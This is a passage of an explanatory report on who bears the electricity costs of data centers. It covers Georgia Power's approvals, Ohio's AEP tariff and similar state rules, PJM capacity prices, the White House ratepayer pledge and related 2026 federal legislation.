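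It is also unclear whether the $556 million is what remains after data centers have paid for the new plants. If it is instead everything they pay apart from fuel, it would cover only about a sixth of the $3.4 billion annual cost. The table of minimum revenues in the public copy of the agreement has no figures.

### Objections to building before customers sign

A month before the vote, the commission's staff had recommended certifying only 3,125 megawatts, about a third of the request. Most of that was power from existing gas plants, which can't run over their construction budgets. The staff would have approved another 4,298 megawatts only if enough data centers signed contracts.

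Their main concern was that signed contracts under the state's new rules supported only about 1,900 megawatts of the request. Since 2025, Georgia Power has been able to require customers with loads of 100 megawatts or more to pay a minimum bill, and to keep paying it if they leave early. But most of the contracts it was planning for dated from 2023 and 2024. Those contracts are shorter and let customers leave without penalty (Trokey, Drugan and Pol, 2025, *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*). Some of the expected data centers had no contract at all.

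The company's short-term forecasts had also been too high. It expected peak demand to grow by 56% between 2025 and 2031, almost entirely because of data centers. But its forecast for the winter of 2027 had fallen by more than 1,000 megawatts since 2023, as projects used less power than expected or dropped out.

Georgia Power replied that the demand was already arriving. A company spokesman pointed to nearly 2,000 megawatts of contracts signed in the previous six months (Now Habersham, *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*). After the vote, the commission said it would have "ample time to alter or reverse" the approvals if data centers didn't sign contracts (Georgia PSC, 2025).

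The staff testimony gives a reason to doubt this. Trokey and colleagues explain that once the commission has certified a plant, it generally can't stop the company from recovering the cost just because nobody needed the plant. It can still refuse costs above the certified amount or costs caused by incompetent construction. They had asked that Georgia Power recover nothing for any plant without contracts behind it until the new customers arrived. The December agreement has the three-year revenue minimum instead.

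The first attempt to reverse part of the approval failed in February 2026, when the commission voted 3–2 against reconsidering. Peter Hubbard, a Democrat who had joined the commission in January, wanted to cancel gas plants that had no signed customers. He warned that data centers might not stay long enough to pay off "the 45-year mortgage" on the plants, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia PSC declines to rethink Georgia Power expansion for data centers*.

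Demand has looked more solid since then. In August 2026 Georgia Power won approval for a contract to supply 3,200 megawatts to a $20 billion OpenAI campus near Savannah, in phases from 2028 to 2032. This brings the total contracted under the new rules to at least 5,100 megawatts. There is now less reason than in 2025 to share the staff's fear that most of the plants would have no customers, though some data centers with signed contracts may still not open.

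### If half the expected load doesn't arrive

Suppose Georgia Power builds the $2 billion gas plant in the earlier example for two data centers of equal size. Each is responsible for $2.6 billion, half of the lifetime cost. The first one stays for all 45 years. The table shows what happens to the second one's half, assuming that its minimum payments cover its full share while its contract lasts.

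| Second data center | It pays | Left for others |
|---|---|---|
| Never signs a contract | $0 | $2.6 billion |
| Leaves after 5 years under an old contract with no exit penalty | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Leaves after 5 years but owes minimum payments for 15 | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Leaves after 5 years but owes minimum payments for 20 | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion |

Even a strict 15-year contract covers less than half of the data center's share of the plant's cost, because the plant lasts 45 years. The same amount would remain uncovered if the data center stayed for the full 15 years and didn't renew.

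The leftover cost goes to Georgia Power's shareholders or its other customers, depending on what the commission allows. The company might reduce the loss by finding a new customer for the power, closing an older plant early, or putting off building the next one. A 15-year-old gas plant could even be a bargain for other customers if new ones have become more expensive.

Half of the whole expansion's $3.4 billion annual cost is $1.7 billion. Georgia Power's customers other than the new data centers might use about 106 billion kilowatt-hours in 2031, if their use stays in proportion to the company's 2025 peak. If they had to pay the full $1.7 billion, the typical household would owe about $16 a month. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the missing data centers pay nothing and the spare plants have no other use. The revenue minimum would also put at least part of the cost on Georgia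 Power through 2031, so the risk to households is greatest after that.

### The August 2026 agreement

The OpenAI contract led to stronger protections. In the *Joint Statement of the Georgia Public Service Commission Staff and Georgia Power* (2026), the company promised that if a data center ends its contract early, it will not try to recover the shortfall from customers that use less than 100 megawatts. It also offered to increase the downward pressure on household bills from $8.50 to $15 a month.

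The first promise covers only the years left in the original contract. In the table, it would protect households if a departing data center's minimum payments were too low, but households could still owe the $1.4 billion that comes due after year 15. The promise also applies only to contracts approved under the new rules, so it doesn't cover older contracts or plants built for data centers that never sign.

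The company will measure the shortfall for all these data centers together. If one leaves and the others pay more than it costs to serve them, their surplus goes toward the shortfall. This protects households from a charge, but it could use up money that would otherwise have lowered their bills.

The $15 depends on Georgia Power signing enough contracts to use all the capacity that the commission certified in December. Liz Coyle, director of the consumer group Georgia Watch, said the agreement was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let costs shift to other customers (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*).

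NRDC (2026) and two other environmental groups had asked the staff to reject the contract unless it had stronger terms, including a length of at least 20 years. They point out that the state usually divides the cost of power plants among customer groups according to each group's demand at the monthly peaks, which they say could assign households about half the cost of plants built for OpenAI. The minimum bill is supposed to prevent that by making OpenAI pay for the equipment it needs, but the groups couldn't check the amount because Georgia Power had redacted the entire contract.

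### Martin and Peskoe on special contracts

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), by two Harvard researchers, makes the best-known argument that such deals cost households money. A utility profits from building, so it wants data centers as customers, and it may have to compete for them with utilities in other states. It can offer a low price in a special contract, which applies to a single customer. If that price doesn't cover the cost of serving the data center, the utility can seek to recover the difference from other customers in its next rate case.

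A rate case can also shift costs to households even if no customer gets a discount. Commissions usually divide the cost of new plants and lines among all customer groups, reasoning that everyone benefits from a larger system. In a 2024 Virginia case, the commission's staff found that a $23 million transmission project would probably not have been needed without a new data center. Under the utility's existing rates, households would pay about half the cost.

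Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centers. Commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis, and few outside groups took part. Opposing a contract is expensive, and any harm to a particular household is small and indirect. Commissioners may also be reluctant to block a project that the governor has already announced.

Their most direct evidence of a utility shifting costs comes from a lawsuit against Duke Energy. Internal documents showed that Duke had offered a large customer a $325 million discount and planned to recover it by raising other customers' rates. The plan became public only because a competing power company sued. But the dispute was over supplying small non-profit utilities, so it shows what a utility may be willing to do but is little evidence of how often data centers get such discounts.

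The paper is convincing about utilities' incentives and the weakness of many reviews. But it doesn't estimate how much households have paid as a result, and a contract approved in a short order may still be fair. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that a data center could pay more than it costs to serve, which would lower other customers' rates. They think this is unlikely because a high price would drive the data center away. A high price may be less of a deterrent now that many developers are struggling to find power.

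### Why confidential contracts are hard to check

Suppose a data center pays a utility $200 million a year. If the utility bases the cost of serving it on the average cost of all its plants, many of them old and partly repaid, that cost might be $180 million, and other customers gain $20 million. If it uses the cost of the new plants it has to build, the figure might be $240 million, and other customers lose $40 million. Experts disagree about which method is right, so to judge the effect on other customers, an outsider needs to know the method as well as the price, the length of the contract and the cost of the plants. Utilities commonly ask to keep these details secret, and Martin and Peskoe found that commissions routinely agree.

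Georgia's rules are better than this in one respect, because they base the minimum bill on the cost of new plants and lines. The commission's staff also see the full contracts, and they concluded after reviewing OpenAI's and six earlier ones that all seven protect other customers. Georgia Power's chief executive, Kim Greene, says "data centers are paying more so families and small businesses can pay less." According to Georgia Power (2026), OpenAI will pay the full cost of the infrastructure it needs and let the utility cut its power supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, which reduces the need for new plants.

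These protections are a substantial answer to Martin and Peskoe, whose paper came out before most of them were adopted. But the public has to take them on trust. Mother Jones' *Democrats will dominate Georgia utility regulator for first time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the staff approved the OpenAI contract without a vote by the commissioners, and that the public got only a summary afterward. Georgia Power has since agreed to publish a summary of each new contract when it files the contract, and a report on its data-center customers twice a year.

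Democrats won control of the commission in November 2026 and will hold three of its five seats from January. Hubbard, who was reelected, plans to hold hearings on why bills are high and to review Georgia Power's forecasts more closely. Georgia Power and its sister company in Alabama are seeking bids for more generation. If they build it all themselves, their parent, Southern Company, could spend $100 billion over five years instead of $85 billion, Swartz reports.

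The 2028 rate case will be the first full chance for outside groups to examine how data-center contracts affect other customers' rates. By then, Georgia Power will already have spent much of the money for the new plants.

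## Ohio's data-center tariff and the state rules that followed

Ohio put its terms in a published tariff that applies to every new data center above a certain size, whereas Georgia's protections for households depend on contracts that the public can't read. Virginia, Wisconsin and New Jersey have since adopted similar rules, known as large-load tariffs.

AEP Ohio delivers electricity to Columbus and many other parts of the state. It had received requests to connect 30,000 megawatts of new data centers in the Columbus area, according to AMP and Buckeye Power's *Joint brief on settlement of AEP data center tariff proceeding* (2025). Peak demand from all its customers has been 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts in recent years. The company stopped connecting new data centers and in May 2024 asked the state for special terms for them. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (2025) approved the terms 5–0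 on July 9, 2025, and they took effect two weeks later.

### What a data center has to pay for

The tariff covers data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. It counts new sites with the same owner together, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting up a project. Each customer reserves a certain amount of capacity and pays for most of it whether or not it uses it. Under the tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026), the minimum is about 60% of reserved capacity for the smallest of these data centers and 85% for those above roughly 117 megawatts. Between 75 and 117 megawatts, the formula is:

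minimum = 57.5 megawatts + (reserved capacity − 75 megawatts)

A data center that reserves 100 megawatts therefore pays for at least 82.5 megawatts, or for 85% of its highest demand in the past 11 months if that is more.

The contract covers a start-up period of up to four years, followed by eight years at full capacity. During the start-up period, the customer must reserve at least half of its final capacity in the first year and 90% in the fourth, and it pays for at least 85% of the capacity it has reserved.

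Suppose a data center connected directly to high-voltage lines reserves 100 megawatts but never uses more than 50. AEP Ohio charges $6.74 per kilowatt each month for this type of connection. Its parent company, AEP, says the earlier minimum in Ohio was 60%.

| Terms | Capacity it pays for | Monthly transmission charge |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 50 MW | $337,000 |
| Earlier minimum of 60% | 60 MW | $404,000 |
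| Data-center tariff | 82.5 MW | $556,000 |

The tariff adds about $152,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, compared with the earlier terms. AEP Ohio passes transmission costs on to customers and corrects the charge over time, so the extra money should reduce what other customers pay. New data centers of this kind also pay a separate $20,000 monthly fee.

An extra $1.8 million a year would hardly affect a company's decision to build a data center that costs $3 billion, based on the earlier figure of about $30 billion per 1,000 megawatts. The long commitment matters more. Minimum transmission charges over a 12-year contract come to about $73 million, and the customer must provide collateral for half of that, about $36 million, when it signs. Companies with high credit ratings and plenty of cash, such as the richest technology companies, are exempt, but the collateral is an obstacle for a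 developer who has a site and no tenant.

After five years at full capacity, a data center can end its contract by paying three years of minimum charges, about $20 million in this example. Leaving doesn't reduce these charges, because the data center would have owed the same amount for the three years left in the contract. It can't pay to leave any earlier. It can transfer up to a quarter of its reserved capacity to another data center, but AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page explains that the two can't exchange money for it beyond certain costs. This prevents companies from reserving capacity to sell it.

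A separate agreement covers the construction period. A developer that cancels a project or delays it by more than a year must reimburse AEP Ohio for the full cost of what the utility built for the project.

The tariff also bars new data centers from a program that bases a customer's transmission charge on its demand during the single hour when the local transmission system was busiest the year before. A data center in that program could shut down for that hour and pay almost nothing for transmission the following year.

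### What happened to the 30,000 megawatts

AEP Ohio next asked the developers in its queue to pay $10,000 to $100,000 for an engineering study and to show that they controlled a site. Projects totaling only about 13,000 megawatts did so, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). After the company presented its plans and contracts, developers signed for 5,642 megawatts. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that 4,842 of those megawatts are in central Ohio and that the projects should be in service by 2030.

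The drop from 30,000 to 13,000 is strong evidence that the queue was full of speculative or duplicate requests, because nobody ready to spend $3 billion on a data center would give it up over a $100,000 fee. The drop from 13,000 to 5,642 is harder to interpret. Some of the developers who then dropped out may have had no tenant or financing, but others may have taken real projects to another utility.

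AEP Ohio still expects about 18,000 megawatts of data centers by 2035, including contracts signed before the tariff, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. That is around twice the utility's recent peak demand. About two thirds of the 18,000 megawatts comes under the older contracts, which keep the 60% minimum and their original length and collateral. The commission could have changed these terms in a rate case that ended in April 2026, but the tariff now in force keeps them for those customers.

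A shorter queue could also help households outside Ohio if it lowered PJM's demand forecast, but the full 30,000 megawatts probably never entered that forecast. AEP told PJM that it started with about 35,000 megawatts of requests in Ohio, kept only customers who controlled land and were prepared to sign, and counted 60% of their demand. Ryan Augsburger, president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, said the lower contract total doesn't change what AEP reports to PJM. Even a cut in the forecast might not have lowered the July 2026 capacity price, which was at its cap.

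### The technology companies' objections

AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, signed the settlement that the commission adopted. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and an affiliate of Meta signed a rival settlement in October 2024 with the Data Center Coalition, several power suppliers and a manufacturers' group, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025). They called their version an "Energy Intensive Customer" tariff, a name that doesn't single out data centers. The Consumers' Counsel described it as favoring "tech giants" at consumers' expense.

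AEP Ohio had also compromised. S&P Global reported that it first proposed a 90% minimum (95% for mobile data centers, such as cryptocurrency mines in containers) and contracts of at least 10 years.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which had sided with the technology companies, published the main objections in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff* (2025). The association calls the tariff discriminatory, says too little evidence supported it, and warns that it will discourage investment.

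The complaint about discrimination has some merit, because a steel mill that reserves 100 megawatts and uses half leaves other customers with the same unused lines as a data center that does so. But data centers were the customers that asked AEP Ohio for about three times the utility's peak demand. A rule for all customers above a certain size would avoid singling out data centers, and Virginia has chosen one.

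The association is challenging the tariff before the Ohio Supreme Court, partly by arguing that the 30,000 megawatts were speculative. The later collapse of the queue supports that argument, but it also helps AEP Ohio's case. If most of the requests weren't serious, the utility needed a way to identify the serious ones before it built lines for them.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) reports that the association's expert witness also testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The commission rejected that testimony. It could still prove right if guaranteed payments encourage AEP to build more lines, since the payments end long before the lines wear out. If a line earns a 7% return and lasts 40 years, a data center that leaves after 12 years would have covered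 at most about 42% of the line's lifetime cost.

*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, argues that the minimum charge, long contracts and exit penalties could drive data centers to other states. Some may have left, but developers still signed up under the new terms for an amount of power equal to more than half of AEP Ohio's existing peak demand. Data centers also have less reason to leave Ohio as other states adopt similar rules.

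### Virginia, Wisconsin and New Jersey

| Rule | Size of customer | Minimum payment | Minimum contract | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Over 25 MW | Up to 85% of reserved capacity, for wires only | 8 years plus a start-up period of up to 4 | In force since July 2025 |
| Dominion, Virginia | 25 MW or more | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 14 years | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| We Energies, Wisconsin | 100 MW or more | Full cost of new power plants | 15 years | Approved April 2026, with a written order to follow |
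| New Jersey | About 50 MW or more | 85% of requested service | 10 years | Signed July 2026, but utilities must write the tariffs |

Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a new rate class, GS-5, in the November 2025 decision that also raised Dominion's rates. The class covers customers of 25 megawatts or more, WYDaily (2025) reports. A state official told lawmakers that it includes both existing and new customers, according to Citizen Portal's *State Corporation Commission orders new GS‑5 rate class for large data‑center customers*.

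Under these terms, a data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation. If it closed during the contract, it would owe the minimum charges for the remaining years. The order also requires collateral and three years' notice before a customer reduces its demand, according to the Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides Dominion's Rates and Profits Go Up*.

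Virginia can include generation because Dominion owns most of the plants that serve its customers. But the commission left open how to divide the cost of generation among different groups of customers, as Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) points out. It asked Dominion to present a plan for this in its 2027 rate case.

A minimum charge protects households from paying for capacity that data centers reserve but don't use. Households may still pay for capacity that data centers do use, depending on how the commission allocates costs among customers. Suppose Dominion builds plants that cost $100 million a year, and it needs them only because of data centers. If the commission divides the cost by peak demand and households account for 40% of the peak, households pay $40 million a year, even if every data center uses all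 the power it reserved.

We Energies, which serves Milwaukee and other parts of Wisconsin, proposed that customers other than data centers pay part of the cost of some new power plants, which it called "capacity-only" generation. The state's Public Service Commission unanimously rejected the proposal on April 24, 2026. It also changed the tariff to keep transmission costs from falling on those customers, according to WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs*. One commissioner said that customers shouldn't pay "a single cent" to subsidize data centers, Wisconsin Public Radio's *State Regulators Change We Energies' Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026) reports.

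The commission also lowered the size threshold to 100 megawatts from the 500 We Energies wanted, and extended the minimum contract to 15 years, according to Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK’d*. The lower threshold means the rules cover many more data centers. The contract length is a weaker protection because, as in Georgia, other customers could have to pay for plants that outlast the contract, unless the agreements for individual plants run longer.

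The April decision was preliminary. Power Wisconsin Forward, which welcomed it, noted that the final written order was still to come.

New Jersey's legislature passed the Data Center Fair Share Act, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in July 2026. The law requires utilities to write tariffs in which data centers guarantee payment for at least 85% of the service they request for at least 10 years. It also creates a separate class of customers and makes data centers pay for the upgrades they cause, according to WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs data center legislation*. Oladimeji (2026), in *New Jersey Lawmakers Approve Bill Creating Large Load Data Center Tariff*, reports that the bill lawmakers passed covers existing data centers as well as new ones and counts related sites together.

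New Jersey lets a data center avoid some of the requirements if it agrees to be flexible about when it uses power or brings its own supply, Utility Dive reports. AEP Ohio, by contrast, gives new data centers no discount on transmission for using less power at the peak. This secures the utility's revenue but gives data centers less reason to draw less from the grid when it is under strain. New Jersey accepts less certain revenue to encourage this. How well its approach works for households depends on how strictly the tariffs define flexibility.

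### Costs that a state tariff can't reassign

A state commission can decide how a utility's customers share the cost of local lines and the utility's own power plants, as well as PJM's charges to the area for regional lines. It can't change prices set in a regional market.

AEP Ohio's data-center tariff affects who pays for transmission and distribution. It has no direct effect on the cost of energy and capacity, which AEP Ohio buys on the market for households that haven't chosen another supplier. Such a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $92 for energy and capacity ($68 and $24, respectively) and $39 for transmission, plus local distribution and smaller charges.

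Even for transmission, the minimum charge sets only how many kilowatts a data center pays for, while a separate decision about cost allocation sets the price per kilowatt. A data center that runs steadily at its full reserved capacity pays a little under 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for transmission, and a household pays 4.3 cents. Part of that gap is reasonable, because households use a larger share of their power at peak times. If the rest is unfair, a higher minimum wouldn't correct it.

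The minimum payments under the Ohio tariff also stay with AEP Ohio's customers. Maryland households help pay for regional lines that PJM ordered partly because of data centers in Ohio, but the tariff gives them no share of those payments.

In August 2026 Ohio's commission added a rule for data centers that return to AEP Ohio's default service, which supplies customers who haven't chosen their own supplier with power the utility buys at auction. Most large customers choose their own supplier, but any customer can return to default service. If a large data center returned suddenly, the utility might have to buy extra power at a high price and spread the cost over all default customers. Suppliers might also bid higher at auction to cover that risk. Data centers must now give 180 days' notice before returning, and AEP Ohio will buy their power separately and charge them the full cost, according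 to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (2026).

This rule closes a gap, but the data center buys electricity from the same regional market as everyone else, so its demand can still raise the price households pay.

New Jersey's law comes closest to dealing with capacity prices. According to the state, it creates a program that lets a new data center offset its capacity obligation by paying to reduce demand elsewhere. Suppose a data center needs 100 megawatts at the peak and pays for batteries and smart thermostats that cut other customers' demand by the same amount at that time. If PJM counts those cuts in its forecast, it doesn't have to buy more capacity, and the data center doesn't push up the price.

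But New Jersey can do this only for its own data centers. A new one in Northern Virginia would raise New Jersey's capacity price as much as before. And when a data center in New Jersey offsets its demand, customers in all 13 PJM states benefit, while New Jersey runs the program.

Virginia and Wisconsin can assign the cost of utility-owned plants to data centers, but they can't stop those data centers from raising wholesale prices in other states.

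### Effects on household bills so far

No study has measured an effect of these tariffs on household bills, and it is too early to expect one. Many of the data centers that signed up under AEP Ohio's tariff won't open for years, and their minimum payments start only when service is ready. Virginia's new rate class hasn't taken effect, and New Jersey's law depends on tariffs that utilities have to write.

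AEP Ohio's rates changed in April 2026 for reasons other than the data-center tariff. The commission let the company collect another $11 million a year for local distribution, instead of the $97 million it had requested. The company said average bills would fall by more than $1 a month. The Ohio Environmental Council expected them to rise by up to $4.38 a month by the end of the year and $10.28 by 2028, according to WVXU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). The disagreement is about temporary refunds and future spending on poles, wires and other equipment, so neither figure is evidence of the tariff's effect.

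New Jersey's governor, citing the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics, said the state's measures would save customers more than $1 billion a year. That estimate covers the administration's wider energy program, not the data-center law alone, according to T&D World's *New Jersey Governor Signs Data Center Fair Share Act*.

To estimate roughly what Ohio's higher minimum might be worth, suppose all 5,642 megawatts of newly contracted data centers open but use only half the capacity they reserved. Raising the minimum from 60% to 85% would make them pay for another 1,410 megawatts, or about $114 million a year at the current transmission rate. Spread over roughly 9,000 megawatts of existing peak demand, that would save about $3 a month for a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak. If the data centers use 85% or more of their reserved capacity, the higher minimum saves households nothing,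 because the data centers would have paid for that capacity anyway.

By comparison, data centers' effect on PJM's capacity price could cost the same household about $9 a month in 2028/29, and the Ohio tariff does not refund that cost.

The tariff may save households more by preventing unnecessary construction. If AEP Ohio had built lines for even a few thousand megawatts of data centers that never opened, its other customers could have spent decades paying for them. Households won't see this saving as a lower bill, and researchers will have trouble measuring it because nobody knows how many of those lines the company would have built.

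## Company pledges and proposals in Congress

A state tariff can't change a price set in a regional market, but a data-center company could in principle agree to protect households in every state. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they guarantee that their data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs.

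### What the companies promised

Three of the five commitments in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) concern who pays. Companies pledge to build, bring or buy the new power supply they need and pay its full cost. They will pay for all the new lines and other delivery equipment their data centers require. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the plants and equipment that serve them whether or not they use the electricity. The other two commitments cover local jobs and the use of companies' backup generators during shortages.

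The promise to pay for unused power resembles the minimum charge in Ohio's tariff. Unlike the tariff, the pledge doesn't specify the share of reserved capacity a company must pay for, the length of the contract or the collateral. A company could therefore fulfill the pledge with a 5-year contract for a plant that lasts 45 years.

The commitment on power supply is also vague. The plants must be "new or otherwise additive", which might include an old plant that would have closed without the company's money. The text doesn't require a plant to open by the time the data center does, or to be on the same grid. A company could open a data center in Virginia in 2028, pay for a new plant in Texas that opens in 2031, and claim to have met the commitment.

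The promise on power lines is clear when a line serves a single data center, but much less clear for a project like Valley Link, which PJM ordered for many customers at once. No single company "requires" such a line, and the pledge doesn't specify how signers would divide the cost.

No agency enforces the pledge, and its text contains no deadlines, audits or penalties. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) reports that it includes no specific new policies and leaves much of the work to state and local regulators. A state commission can enforce a contract or tariff that a company accepts because of the pledge, but not the guarantee that household costs won't rise.

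### Governors, utilities and developers

In July 2026 President Trump extended the pledge to 23 governors and 187 utilities and data-center developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*. The utilities include Duke Energy, Southern Company and American Electric Power, the parent of AEP Ohio. On its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page, the White House answers doubts about enforcement by saying everyone who sets power prices has now made a commitment.

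The 23 governors promised only to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", and in most states a commission sets rates, not the governor. All 23 are Republicans, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. They therefore don't include the Democratic governors of Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Virginia, where PJM's capacity prices and power lines matter a great deal.

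The Environmental Protection Agency says the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses (EPA, 2026). That figure is probably the share of power delivered by the utilities that signed, so it doesn't mean that 80% of households are protected from higher bills.

Adding developers to the pledge may be more useful. Technology companies rent much of their data center space from other firms, and rented data centers are the kind that Rana, Kaps and Netessine linked to higher prices. Two of the biggest landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty, signed in July.

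### Why paying for a power plant may not be enough

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, argues that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. A data center that pays for its own power plant remains in the demand forecast for the capacity auction, so it can still raise the price for everyone else.

In the simplified auction described earlier, 3,000 megawatts of new data centers raise the capacity price from $30 to $270 per megawatt-day, and other customers pay $8.5 billion a year more. If the data centers' owners pay for 3,000 megawatts of new plants, but the plants open three years after the data centers, the price stays at $270 for those three years and other customers pay an extra $25.5 billion in total. The owners' spending on the plants does not reduce that amount, even if it covers their full cost.

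If the new plants open on time and offer their capacity cheaply, the price can go back to $30. The objection is strongest when data centers open before their plants. This is likely, because a gas plant can take years to build. The objection also applies when companies pay for too little capacity. At PJM's target reserve of 20%, 3,000 megawatts of peak demand requires about 3,600 megawatts of plants. A solar farm that generates as much electricity in a year as a data center uses may supply very little of the data center's power on a winter evening.

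Owning enough power plants protects a company from high capacity prices, just as it protects a utility. But because PJM's capacity price is at its cap, new plants might not lower other customers' bills soon, even if they open on time.

Bowring's solution is the separate auction for new data centers. Less drastically, PJM could leave a data center out of the forecast until its power plant is ready, but the data center would then have to wait or accept power cuts during shortages.

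The industry generally replies that data centers already cover their own costs. The E3 report for the Data Center Coalition found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized them in the past. This doesn't answer Bowring's objection, which concerns the market price and would apply even if every utility charged data centers enough.

There is little evidence so far that the pledge has led companies to make payments. Neither the July announcement nor the White House's March fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), gives an amount that any company has paid. OpenAI's contract in Georgia and the data-center contracts in Ohio commit companies to large payments, but under state rules that took effect in 2025, so the companies would owe that money even without the pledge.

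### Anthropic's promise to cover price increases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was not one of the seven companies that signed in March, but it has separately promised to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centers. This promise could directly address Bowring's objection because it concerns the price other people pay as well as the cost of plants and lines, though the increases are difficult to measure.

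Suppose a company has a 1,000-megawatt data center in PJM's forecast for 2028/29. If PJM had taken only that data center out of the July 2026 auction, the price would have stayed at the cap because the region was 6,831 megawatts short, so by this method the company owes nothing. But together, the 21,470 megawatts of data centers in the forecast will add about $4.2 billion to other customers' costs that year. If each data center is responsible for a share of that cost in proportion to its size, the company owes about $200 million.

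The proportional method is fairer because, under the other method, every owner could show that its own data center made no difference, even though the data centers together raised everyone's charges. The cost also wouldn't be prohibitive, since $200 million a year is less than 1% of the roughly $30 billion it takes to build a data center of that size.

The company would also have to estimate its effect on energy prices by modeling which power plants would have run without its demand. Then it would need a way to repay households. PJM's capacity price applies in 13 states and Washington, D.C., so a credit from the local utility would miss most of the households that paid more. Such a pledge is hard to judge without a published method and someone outside the company to apply it.

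### Two bills on who pays

Congress considered two bills in 2026 that would have turned parts of the pledge into rules. Neither has become law, but a broader energy law that President Trump signed on December 3 contains some of the same ideas.

| Measure | Who has to act | Customers covered | Costs covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State regulators, who must consider a standard | Data centers of 100 MW or more | New power plants, transmission and distribution | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
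| GRID Savings Act | FERC | Large users, with a threshold above 100 MW | Transmission | Introduced, not passed |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | FERC and utilities | Data centers and other computing sites | Transmission, plus some retail costs | Law |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), in a committee version, sets out a standard under which a utility would charge each large data center the "full, incremental cost" of the upgrades it needs. In the earlier example of plants that cost $100 million a year and serve only data centers, households would pay nothing instead of $40 million.

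Data centers would also have to provide money or financial guarantees before work began, and they would still owe the cost if they ended their contracts, according to the bill tracker PRIA. State regulators, and utilities that no state regulates, would have a year to begin considering the standard or schedule a hearing, and two years to adopt or reject it.

The House passed the bill 417–3 on September 16. Two weeks later, a Senate vote to take it up failed, with 57 in favor and 60 needed (KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*). Opponents mainly objected that the protections were optional (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). They were optional, although a mandatory hearing would at least have given consumer advocates a chance to argue for the standard. The bill would have had the least effect in states such as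 Ohio and Virginia, because its deadlines exempt states that have already considered or adopted something comparable.

Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico introduced the GRID Savings Act in August. The bill would make large electricity users pay for the grid upgrades they need, under the same basic rules that have applied to new power plants for two decades, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026). These users could also choose to fund major regional lines in exchange for transmission service.

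Heinrich's bill is stronger in one way because FERC would impose the rules, so a state couldn't decline them. But it covers only transmission, while the House bill also covers power plants and local wires. According to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*, Heinrich's bill would also reopen disputes about jurisdiction. FERC regulates transmission between states, and states regulate the retail service that a data center buys from its utility.

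### The December 2026 law

The House gave final approval to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1 by a vote of 249–176. Most of the law is about faster permits for energy projects, but Section 2107 concerns who pays for data centers. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* describes the section's terms.

Section 2107 changes a FERC policy from 1994. Under that policy, a utility could generally charge a transmission customer a share of the existing system's cost or the extra cost of serving that customer, whichever was higher, but not both. FERC now has 90 days, until early March 2027, to revise the policy so that charges to data centers account for both. Utilities must subtract the payments for extra costs from the total they collect from everyone.

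In the earlier example of a utility whose existing lines cost $400 million a year, a data center accounts for 10% of sales and needs another $30 million a year of lines. If all customers share the combined cost, the data center pays $43 million and the others pay $387 million. If the data center instead pays 10% of the old cost plus all of the new cost, it pays $70 million and the others pay $360 million. Under this second method, other customers pay less than they would without the data center, however expensive the new lines are, as long as the data center stays and the utility counts all the costs the data center causes.

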